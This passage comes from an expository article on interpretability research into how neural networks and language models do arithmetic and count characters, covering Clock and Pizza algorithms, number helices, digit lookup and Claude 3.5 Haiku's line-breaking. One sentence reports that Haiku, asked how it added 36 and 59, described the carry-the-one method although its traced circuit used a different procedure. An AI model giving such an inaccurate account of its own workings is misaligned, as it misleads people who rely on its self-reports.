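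They also derived a limit on the error from the weights alone, though it is much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent. The Clock evidence left open whether neurons that follow the formula at the 59 angles that occur could do something entirely different in between. The limit rules this out for these neurons because it doesn't depend on which numbers go in, so on any one circle it also covers angles that belong to no whole number.

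In 100 of 151 training runs, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the integration error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles.

When Yip and colleagues compared the main network's complete logits with the two formulas, however, the Clock formula fitted better. It explained 98 per cent of the variance, against 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. Yet this network's attention cannot multiply anything. To resolve the puzzle, the researchers split ReLU into two parts, using

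$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|.$$

The logits from the absolute-value part fitted the Pizza formula at 99 per cent and the Clock formula at 85 per cent. The rest of the network's output contains weaker waves at twice the main frequency. These waves contribute most to the correct answer when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, so they partly cancel the factor that distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock.

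This weakens one piece of evidence for the original Clock. Clock terms explained 95 per cent of the logit variance, but they can explain even more in a network that averages its inputs.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza is a mistake. They report that, in the published Clock example where they found the disc, the neurons are most active when $a$ and $b$ are close together on the circle, which was supposed to be typical of the Pizza. They also recalculated gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance for many networks, using every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ instead of a random sample. Networks with learned attention had a wide range of values, and neither measure always separated them from networks with fixed attention.

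They conclude that all these networks approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to the angle of the sum, and differ only in the intermediate shapes. For example, when a network received $a$ and $b$ side by side instead of added together, the inputs to its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

Their evidence against a pure Clock is strong, but they go too far in claiming that the two designs do the same thing. In their own statistical comparison, they label the gap in gradient symmetry between fixed and learned attention a "very strong difference". They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks receive a wave in $a + b$ as well as separate waves in $a$ and $b$. Adding the embeddings cannot produce a wave in $a + b$, so attention must be doing some multiplication. Zhong and colleagues had allowed for mixtures,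 in which a network treats some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They had also seen a Pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a standard network and then fade. Networks with learned attention probably lie at various points between the two algorithms.

The embeddings don't show where a network lies on this range. The fixed-attention and standard networks both had clean circles but differed in their gradients and logits.

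### Cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract description that covers both algorithms. It starts from *cosets*, which here are sets of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number. Grouping the numbers from 0 to 11 by their remainder after division by 3 gives three cosets of evenly spaced numbers: {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}.

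The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when a modulus is the product of numbers that share no factors, as 12 is the product of 3 and 4. A number modulo 12 is then completely determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. So one can add 8 and 6 modulo 12 in two smaller sums:

- On division by 3, the remainders of 8 and 6 are 2 and 0. They add up to 2, so the answer is in {2, 5, 8, 11}.
- On division by 4, the remainders are 0 and 2. They also add up to 2, so the answer is in {2, 6, 10}.

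Only 2 is in both sets.

Circles can represent these cosets. At frequency 4, each hour moves the point by 120 degrees, so the twelve hours land on three points, one for each remainder on division by 3. At frequency 3, they land on four points. A network with these two circles could carry out the theorem exactly.

A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind, but something similar happens. On the circle for $k = 14$, eight steps make almost one full turn, so the nearest neighbours of 2 are 10 and 107, followed by 18 and 99. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*: one starts from a number and takes some steps of a fixed size in both directions. At $k = 35$ the step is 42. With two steps each way, the approximate cosets around 2 are

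$$\{99, 107, 2, 10, 18\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{31, 73, 2, 44, 86\},$$

and again only 2 is in both. An approximate coset thus contains the answers that one circle cannot easily tell apart. Adding up the scores from several circles rules out the wrong ones, just as intersecting the sets does. Two circles aren't always enough. With five steps each way, 18 would be in both sets, which is why an answer off by 16 scored highly on both circles in the earlier table.

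On this account, the Clock and the Pizza both implement an "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a search program that store their data differently but follow the same strategy.

They prove that a neuron is active only on approximate cosets, assuming its input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. This assumption has good support, since accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when the researchers replaced every neuron's input with fitted waves in networks made only of MLP layers. In transformers with several MLP layers, the fit also needed waves in $a + b$ after the first MLP layer.

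For prime moduli, the coset account mostly restates the finding that the neurons follow waves. The paper acknowledges that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. A wave is positive over half of its circle, so the approximate coset for a typical neuron contains about half of all the numbers, and the definition would allow it to contain all of them.

Composite moduli offer a better test, because a network could learn exact cosets rather than approximate ones. Modulo 66, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. However, they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that gave no exact cosets. A network that followed the theorem exactly would need a full set.

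### Is the number still a variable?

The Pizza algorithm depends on the order of the numbers around the circle, because shuffling them would move the midpoints of pairs with the same sum off their shared line. Raising $a$ by 1 turns this line by $w/2$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. By the use criterion, $a$ and $b$ are therefore variables in the fixed-attention network, as they are in a Clock. The criterion doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, because we can know that later layers operate on an angle without knowing which operations they perform.

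The sum is harder to classify because the answer depends on which part of the network counts as the reader. A single neuron in the MLP layer responds to midpoints in half of the disc and favours a range of answers, so it resembles a detector for a broad category without sharp boundaries. But all the neurons that read one circle together double the angle smoothly. The sum is therefore a variable under the use criterion only if the whole group counts as the reader.

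The disc also contains a quantity that the task doesn't require. A midpoint's distance from the centre reveals how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and the logits grow and shrink with that distance. Later layers therefore respond to the quantity, but the algorithm doesn't need it, and the double-frequency waves partly remove its effect. If any influence on the output counted as use, $a - b$ would also be a variable here. It seems better to require that the later computation do something with the quantity that helps explain how the network gets its answers.

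Reading cosets as categories works well for the last step, where several circles together single out one of the possible answers. "Leaves remainder 2 on division by 3" is a property in the same way as "ends in 3", and intersecting sets means checking which properties a number has. But the network must first compute which coset the sum belongs to, which requires combining the remainders of $a$ and $b$. Approximate cosets also have no sharp boundaries. A neuron's response weakens gradually with each step away from its peak, and the set of likely answers shifts by one when $a$ goes up by one. An approximate coset is in effect a stretch of the circle, so the coset description still relies on the order that makes the angle usable as a variable. The descriptions in terms of cosets and angles may both be correct, which is a general difficulty for definitions by use.

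The category reading is strongest when an exact coset leaves very few points on the circle. With three remainders there are only nine pairs to add, and a table listing them would be as simple as a rotation. As with readers A and B, only the weights or the response to points in between would show whether the network had learned the table or the rotation.

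## Two-digit addition in language models: number helices or digit lookup

A language model learns to add from ordinary text, and its sums do not wrap around as they do in modular addition. Many models can complete "36+59=" in one step. One explanation is that they place both numbers on a set of circles and add the angles, much like the Clock. Another is that they look up the last digit (6 + 9 ends in 5) and separately estimate the size of the sum. Good evidence supports both explanations, but most of the evidence for one also fits the other.

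### A line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open language models, each with six to eight billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. Every number and every sum in this range is a single token for all three models, so a model has to produce the whole answer at once.

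To find out how GPT-J represents numbers, the researchers recorded its residual stream after the first layer for the numbers from 0 to 360. A Fourier transform showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Between 0 and 99, the activations also rose almost steadily along one direction. To cover both patterns, the researchers modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a),\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big].$$

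$B(a)$ is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix $C$ gives each a direction in the residual stream. $T$ is the *period*, the number of steps to go once around a circle. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix. Here four circles share one line, and the researchers call the result a generalized helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because the wave with that period was prominent and partly because we write numbers in base 10.

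Take 36. It makes 18 full turns of the period-2 circle and ends up at 0 degrees. It makes 7.2 turns of the period-5 circle (72 degrees), 3.6 turns of the period-10 circle (216 degrees) and 0.36 of a turn of the period-100 circle (129.6 degrees). Its coordinates are therefore

$$B(36)=(36,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0.31,\ 0.95,\ -0.81,\ -0.59,\ -0.64,\ 0.77).$$

To get from 36 and 59 to 95, one adds the positions on the line and the angles on each circle:

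| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

On the period-10 circle, for instance, angles of 216 and 324 degrees add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Every number that ends in 5 lies at 180 degrees.

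For whole numbers, the three short circles contain no information beyond the last digit. The period-2 circle has only two occupied points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The number's size comes from the line and the period-100 circle. So the helix contains the exact last digit and the number's size, which a model would also need if it looked up the last digit and estimated the rest.

### Patching in the fitted helix

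To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it into the model. For the prompt 21 + 59, for example, they would replace the activation of "21" with the fitted helix for 36 and measure how much the logit for 95 rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with other replacements. The table gives the result at the best layer.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit of the right answer |
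|---|---|
| The full activation for the number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The principal components are the nine directions in which the activations vary most, but the helix, which also has nine coordinates, did better. The polynomial did badly because it is a smooth curve, which can represent a number's size but cannot go up and down with every change of the last digit. The helix's line adds little to its circles.

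As a control, the researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and patching it in had no useful effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20 per cent. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The helix's components aren't unique to GPT-J, since Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found similar waves across several families of models.

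The helix did less well outside addition. It beat the principal components when GPT-J subtracted 23 or worked out whether a number was even. It did worse than them when the model divided by 5 and dropped the remainder (4.55 against 5.24), multiplied by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) or solved $x - a = 0$ for $x$ (4.56 against 4.77). The equation result is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat $a$. Something in the activation besides the helix must help identify the number.

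Patching shows that GPT-J depends on the information in the helix when it adds, but it can't show whether later layers treat the last digit as an angle or as one of ten categories. Any function of the last digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, and the helix includes three of these periods. The period-10 circle alone puts the ten digits at ten different points. A later layer that used a lookup table of last digits could therefore find the right entry from the fitted helix, and the patch would restore the right answer.

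In another control, the researchers fitted the period-100 circle to every number that doesn't end in 3. The omitted numbers still fell roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is good evidence that the circle is continuous, but it concerns only how the activations are arranged.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds 36 and 59 in three steps. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for 36 and 59 to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine the two helices at that position into the helix for 95. Finally, the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits, and the logit for 95 should be the highest.

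The researchers found that 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84 per cent of the effect that all the heads together had on the answer. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for the two inputs, five pass the finished helix for the sum to the output, and four do some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs had 95 per cent of the effect of all the MLPs. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs look more and more like the helix for the sum, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, more of their effect on the logits is direct.

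About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for the model to answer 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. For each neuron, the researchers modelled the input to its non-linear function as a combination of linear terms and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted values, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance. Waves in $a$ and $b$ dominated in the neurons of layers 14 to 18, and waves in $a+b$ dominated in later layers.

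There is a helix for each input and a helix for the sum, but it's unclear how the MLPs get from the input helices to the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the addition formulas of the original Clock, but they say they could not isolate this step and note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either.

This matters because they count a model as using the Clock if it builds the helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. The Pizza algorithm would also pass that test, and so would a lookup table whose entry for 6 and 9 placed the answer at 180 degrees on the period-10 circle. The title of their paper therefore claims more than their experiments establish. They have shown that the middle layers take in circles and produce circles, but not that those layers use trigonometry to do so.

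The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, because the helix for the sum explained less of its behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified algorithm, and they suspect the reason is its *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input. But the Clock needs multiplication, so gating could in principle make the Clock easier to learn.

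### Rules for ranges and remainders

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In their account, many neurons each follow a simple rule about the numbers. Some respond when an input or the answer falls in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder on division or matches a pattern of digits. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

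For 36 + 59, one neuron might support every answer between 90 and 100. Another might support every answer that ends in 5, and a third might respond because 36 is even. No single neuron identifies 95, but together they support it more than any other number.

Nikankin and colleagues first showed that roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for correct answers. They then looked for a rule for each of the 3,200 most influential neurons per operation in Llama3-8B and found one for 91 per cent of them. When they disabled all the neurons that follow one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. They also tested choosing the neurons to disable separately for each prompt. Disabling neurons whose rules fitted the prompt lowered accuracy far more than disabling the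 same number whose rules didn't.

They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. The rules appeared gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, memorised its training pairs first.

These experiments are strong evidence that particular neurons matter for particular sums. They are weaker evidence against rotation, because the method for matching neurons to rules can't distinguish a rule from a wave. To test the rule "the sum ends in 5", the researchers counted the prompts that satisfy it, took the same number of prompts on which the neuron scored highest, and checked whether more than 60 per cent were the same. If a neuron's activity and its effect on the logits both follow a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5, its top prompts are exactly the sums that end in 5, so it matches the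 rule perfectly. The neuron also responds to sums that end in 4 or 6, at 81 per cent of its peak, but the test uses only the top prompts.

A neuron can therefore belong both to the bag of heuristics and to a group that adds angles. Nikankin and colleagues call the waves a partial view, because many other features and rules are also involved. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons in the heuristics paper behave unlike any they found in GPT-J.

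### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit on its own circle. They trained probes to find, for each digit position, a plane in which the digits 0 to 9 lie in order around a circle. On unseen numbers, the probes recovered every digit with 91 per cent accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was at most about 20 per cent in most other bases, and below 1 per cent with a single circle for the whole number. The result is more surprising for Llama, which has a separate token for every number up to 999, than for Mistral, which processes numbers one digit at a time.

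Digit circles and the helix both represent the last digit on a period-10 circle, but they represent the tens differently. A tens-digit circle places all the numbers from 30 to 39 at the same point, 108 degrees, while the helix's period-100 circle places 36 at 129.6 degrees, six tenths of the way from 30 to 40.

The two schemes handle the carry differently. To add 36 and 59 with one circle per digit, the model computes a last digit of 5 from 6 + 9 and a tens digit of 8 from 3 + 5. It must then detect that 6 + 9 is more than 9 and raise the 8 to 9. The period-100 circle needs no separate carry step, because the units contribute 21.6 and 32.4 degrees, 54 in total, which moves the sum one and a half tens further round.

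Levy and Geva tested their circles by intervention. They gave Llama prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the expected answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. It came close in about half. To explain the misses, Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or that some information had already moved elsewhere in the model before they intervened.

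The helix suggests that one of those other representations could be the period-2 circle. Changing the last digit by 5 always switches a number between even and odd, so if the researchers flipped the period-10 circle but left the period-2 circle alone, later layers received contradictory information about the same digit. Nobody seems to have tested this, but flipping both circles together would be an easy way to do so.

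Baeumel and others found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token, according to a summary in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026). These circuits must still handle carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) conclude in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models rely on a heuristic that looks ahead by one digit. That is enough for 36 + 59, because the 6 and 9 determine whether to carry into the tens. It isn't enough for the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, which depends on whether the tens produce a carry. Since 4 + 5 = 9, they do so only if the units also produce one. They found that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for longer sums, where the carries are more complicated.

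### A lookup table beside an estimate

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, computes 36 + 59. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a trained approximation made of *features*, units that are each active on relatively few inputs. The researchers then draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer. They name each feature after the inputs that activate it.

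For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On the precise path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums that end in 5. On the rough path, a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activates one for sums near 92. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

The estimate can be rough. Answers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 picks out 95. The carry needs no separate step, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes it. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1, although the graph showed a different procedure.

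The strongest evidence for a lookup table is that the feature for 6 and 9 has the same role in very different texts. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and in a bibliography, where volume 36 of a journal appeared next to its year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Suppressing the feature affected the output mainly through the features for the sum, and only weakly by a direct route, as one would expect of an intermediate step.

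Here too, a model that used a rotation would pass the main test, because nine plus nine ends in 8 whether the model looks it up or adds two angles. The approximation also consists of features that are mostly inactive, so it is likely to break any smooth operation into pieces that look like entries in a table. A hundred features for pairs of last digits might be pieces of a single addition of angles, much as ten features covered the curve of character counts mentioned earlier. To find out, one would have to check whether the feature for 6 and 9 responds at all to 6 and 8, and whether disabling it affects the neighbouring sums.

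### What the mistakes rule out

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is usually off by exactly ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9 per cent were ten too high. For 36 + 59, typical mistakes would be 85 and 105.

The helix predicts this. If later layers score each answer by its angle to the sum, as in the Clock, and all four circles have equal weight, the scores are:

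| Answer off by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

In the helix account, an answer that is off by ten differs from the correct one only on the period-100 circle. But a model that looks up the last digit and combines it with a rough estimate of the sum can make the same mistake. If the last digit is 5 and the estimate slips from 92 to 89, the nearest candidate changes from 95 to 85.

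The mistakes do count against some simpler accounts. A model that stored numbers only as points on a line should be off by one or two, and answer 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the best straight line through GPT-J's activations. The line fitted very well, but fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 came out right, against more than 80 per cent for the model itself. Levy and Geva make a similar point about Llama 3 8B, since most of its errors when adding seven numbers were exact multiples of 10 or 100.

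When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is off by exactly ten almost three quarters of the time. If the tens digit were a label with no order, distant tens should be as common a mistake as neighboring ones. Some component must therefore represent which tens are close to each other.

Failing to carry the one would also produce answers that are ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among GPT-J's answers that were ten too low. They now suspect that the errors arise in the step that turns the finished helix into logits.

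Carries seem to matter more in longer sums. Bolton and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Wen and others examined the addition of ten-digit numbers. In their account, a network computes the carry as a noisy quantity and then rounds it down. The units of 36 + 59 add up to 15, so the carry is 1.5, which safely rounds down to 1. The units of 36 + 54 add up to 10, so the carry is exactly 1.0, and a little noise could turn it into 0 and the answer into 80. Wen and others found that errors clustered around these boundaries. If they are right, the carry begins as a variable and becomes a property before the network uses it to choose a digit.

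### One layer of Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, the 2026 study in which Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about months by adding plain numbers, provides the most direct recent test. The researchers searched for small subspaces of the residual stream in which they could swap one piece of information at a time. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap either of the two numbers and get the expected answer. Just after it, they could swap the sum, but no longer either number on its own. Most of the addition therefore seems to happen in this one MLP, whereas in GPT-J it is spread over several.

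They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP, which the model uses for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each neuron writes to the circle whose period matches that of its own activity. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, which took part in the research, describes the groups as solving several small sums in parallel. For 36 + 59, the remainders on division by 2 are 0 and 1, which add up to 1. On division by 5 they are 1 and 4, whose sum leaves a remainder of 0, and on division by 10 they are 6 and 9, whose sum leaves a remainder of 5.

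This makes the heuristics and the helix more compatible. The 28 neurons specialise in remainders, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect, and they are organised by the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. They are also unlikely to form a lookup table with one neuron for every pair of last digits, which would need 55 neurons even if 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 shared an entry. But the neurons could share the entries in some less obvious way, and the rest of the layer may contribute.

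To test whether the model uses the circles, the researchers trained probes for them on ordinary addition, then used the probes to change the sum while the model answered questions about months. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, so turning the circles to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes generally had the intended effect, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. This suggests that later layers also get information about the sum from elsewhere, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

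In another experiment, the researchers moved the sum from a months question into an addition prompt. The model gave the expected number, such as 14, but the probability of 114 also rose. These two numbers lie at the same point on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers' explanation is that questions about months never need the hundreds digit, so the model may not represent it there.

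### Adding angles and looking up digits at once

The interventions so far moved models from one whole number to another. Two further tests would do more to separate an addition of angles from a lookup:

| Test on 36 + 59 | Adding angles | Looking up the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the fitted helix for 36 | The logit for 95 rises | The logit for 95 rises |
| Replace 6 and 9 with 9 and 9 | The answer ends in 8 | The answer ends in 8 |
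| Move the last digit gradually from 6 to 7 | Support shifts gradually from 95 to 96 | Support jumps from 95 to 96 |
| Disable the components most active for 6 and 9 | Sums with nearby digits suffer too | Only sums of 6 and 9 suffer |

The gradual test works best on the period-10 circle. On the period-2 circle, every whole number has a sine of zero, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the sine component was negligible in GPT-J's activations. The "circle" is therefore two points, with no natural values between them for the test to pass through. It also makes little sense to ask whether a model adds angles or looks up parities here, because adding two angles of 0 or 180 degrees is the same operation as using a four-row table in which equal parities give an even sum and different parities an odd one.

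The size of the sum, by contrast, is a variable in both explanations by the use criterion, because an estimate of it has to change by roughly the right amount when either number changes, whatever the two numbers are. GPT-J's mistakes also show that neighbouring tens are easy to confuse. Size is still a variable if the estimate consists of overlapping features such as "near 92", provided that the features together respond in an orderly way as the sum grows.

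The dispute is therefore mainly about the last digit. A model could treat the last digit as a category and the number's size as a quantity, as the Anthropic graph suggests Haiku does. The helix is also compatible with this, since it keeps the last digit and the size in largely separate directions, which different neurons could use in different ways.

There is some evidence that models can keep one kind of information while losing another. Bolton and colleagues looked at multiplication errors in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the right parity 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. The Llama and Gemma models they tested didn't show the parity effect, but those models also got far fewer answers right. An account that is correct for Qwen, GPT-J or Haiku may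 be wrong for the others, even if all of them place numbers on the same circles.

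## Counting characters to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in text of fixed width. The model compares two lengths, which is simpler than adding two numbers, and a team at Anthropic could read much of this comparison from the weights of a few attention heads.

Old emails, source code and court rulings often start a new line before any word that would go past a maximum width. To predict the line break, a model needs to know how many characters are already on the line, the maximum width, and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, because the input consists of numbered tokens that don't indicate how many characters they stand for.

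In the team's main example, a text about engineers choosing a metal has lines of up to 50 characters. Its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it. Since 42 + 9 = 51, Haiku should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes four characters and fits.

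The prompt never states the line width. Its first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so this line only shows that the width is between 49 and 52. If the width were 51, "aluminum" would just fit. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the evidence from several earlier lines.

The wider analysis used ordinary prose with its original line breaks removed, rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

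### A curve of counts

The researchers averaged Haiku's activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions.

Ten features cover the curve, each active over its own range of character counts. At the word "called", for instance, a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for roughly 45 to 65 are both active. The ranges get wider as the count grows.

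After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This is compatible with the counts lying on a curve rather than a straight line, because the probe only needs one direction in which the curve keeps rising, just as one can tell the steps of a spiral staircase apart by height alone.

Haiku builds the count from several rough estimates. Five attention heads in layer 0 produce much of it. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. One head's output indicates a count of 5 to 20 while the head attends to the line break and around 40 once it no longer does, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line and classifies the count only coarsely, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

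Heads in layer 1 then refine the estimate, but probes that pick one of the 150 counts after this layer are still typically off by about five characters. That error is too large for the aluminum prompt, where the word is one character too long. The code becomes more precise over the next two layers.

### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model stores the count at the current token, here "called", and the width of the previous line at the line break that ended it. An attention head can combine the two. It multiplies the activation at the current token by one matrix to get a *query*, and the activation at each earlier token by another matrix to get a *key*. The dot product of the query with a key determines how much the head attends to the earlier token.

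Before this step, the codes for count and width are not very similar. The researchers trained a probe for every count and every width, then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each count best matched the equal width, but the similarity was at most about 0.25. Applying one head's query and key matrices raised the maximum to about 1, and each count then best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The researchers call heads like the first one *boundary heads* because they attend to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

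A circle shows why the same matrices can work for every width. Suppose that each character takes up 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that turns all the counts by 16 degrees moves 42 to the point for 50. The dot product of a rotated count $i$ and a width $k$ is then

$$\cos 2(k-i-8)^\circ,$$

which is largest when eight characters remain, whatever the width. This is the kind of rotation that reader A performed on the twelve-hour clock, except that here its purpose is to line up two quantities rather than to produce a new one.

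A single circle gives a very broad peak, with the dot product still at 0.77 when 28 characters are left. Adding circles that turn faster narrows the peak, as it did in modular addition, and the curve has extra directions that could contain them. The real curve is approximately a set of circles. Sines and cosines explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

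A linear map can slide a circle along itself, but it can't do this for every curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a simulation of 100 points confined to a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a curve with ripples like those in Haiku's. The paper notes that curves of this kind generally have no linear map that slides them along themselves, but Haiku's curve does. By the geometry criterion, then, Haiku's curve qualifies as a variable encoding because it has such a map, not just because it is smooth.

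### Why not a single number?

If Haiku instead stored each length as a single number, so that 42 was 42 steps along one direction, the dot product of a count and a width would be their product.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Product | Dot product after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 0.44 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0.96 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | 4,200 | −0.17 |
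| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 1.00 |

The product is twice as large for a line with 58 characters left as for one with eight, so no threshold on it could identify lines that are nearly full. Rescaling or shifting the numbers doesn't help, because for any given width the product would still rise or fall steadily with the count and could not peak just before the end of the line.

This is the researchers' first reason for the extra dimensions, but it only applies if the dot product contains nothing except the two lengths. If the query also contained a constant 1 and the key a constant −1, the result could be

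$$(i,\ 1)\cdot(-1,\ k)=k-i,$$

which is exactly the number of characters left. A transformer can supply such constants, so the argument is weaker than it looks.

Their second reason, resolution, is more convincing. If neighbouring counts have to be a fixed distance apart to stand out from the noise, then on a straight line from the origin, 150 must lie 150 times as far out as 1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer reads them, which mostly preserves differences in direction. If the counts lie on a straight line that passes one step away from the origin, 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart as seen from the origin, but 41 and 42 are only 0.03 degrees apart. On a circle, all 150 counts can be 2.4 degrees from their neighbours.

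### From characters left to a decision

A boundary head's output depends on how strongly it attends to the line break. That attention rises and falls as the line fills up, so a single head gives similar outputs at two distances from the end. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17.

Two other heads in the same layer resolve the ambiguity by rotating the counts by different amounts. The first head's output changes most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters left, the second's when there are 10 to 20, and the third's when there are 5 to 15. Each output varies almost along a straight line. The sum of the three outputs is a curve in two dimensions, on which the possible distances are evenly spaced.

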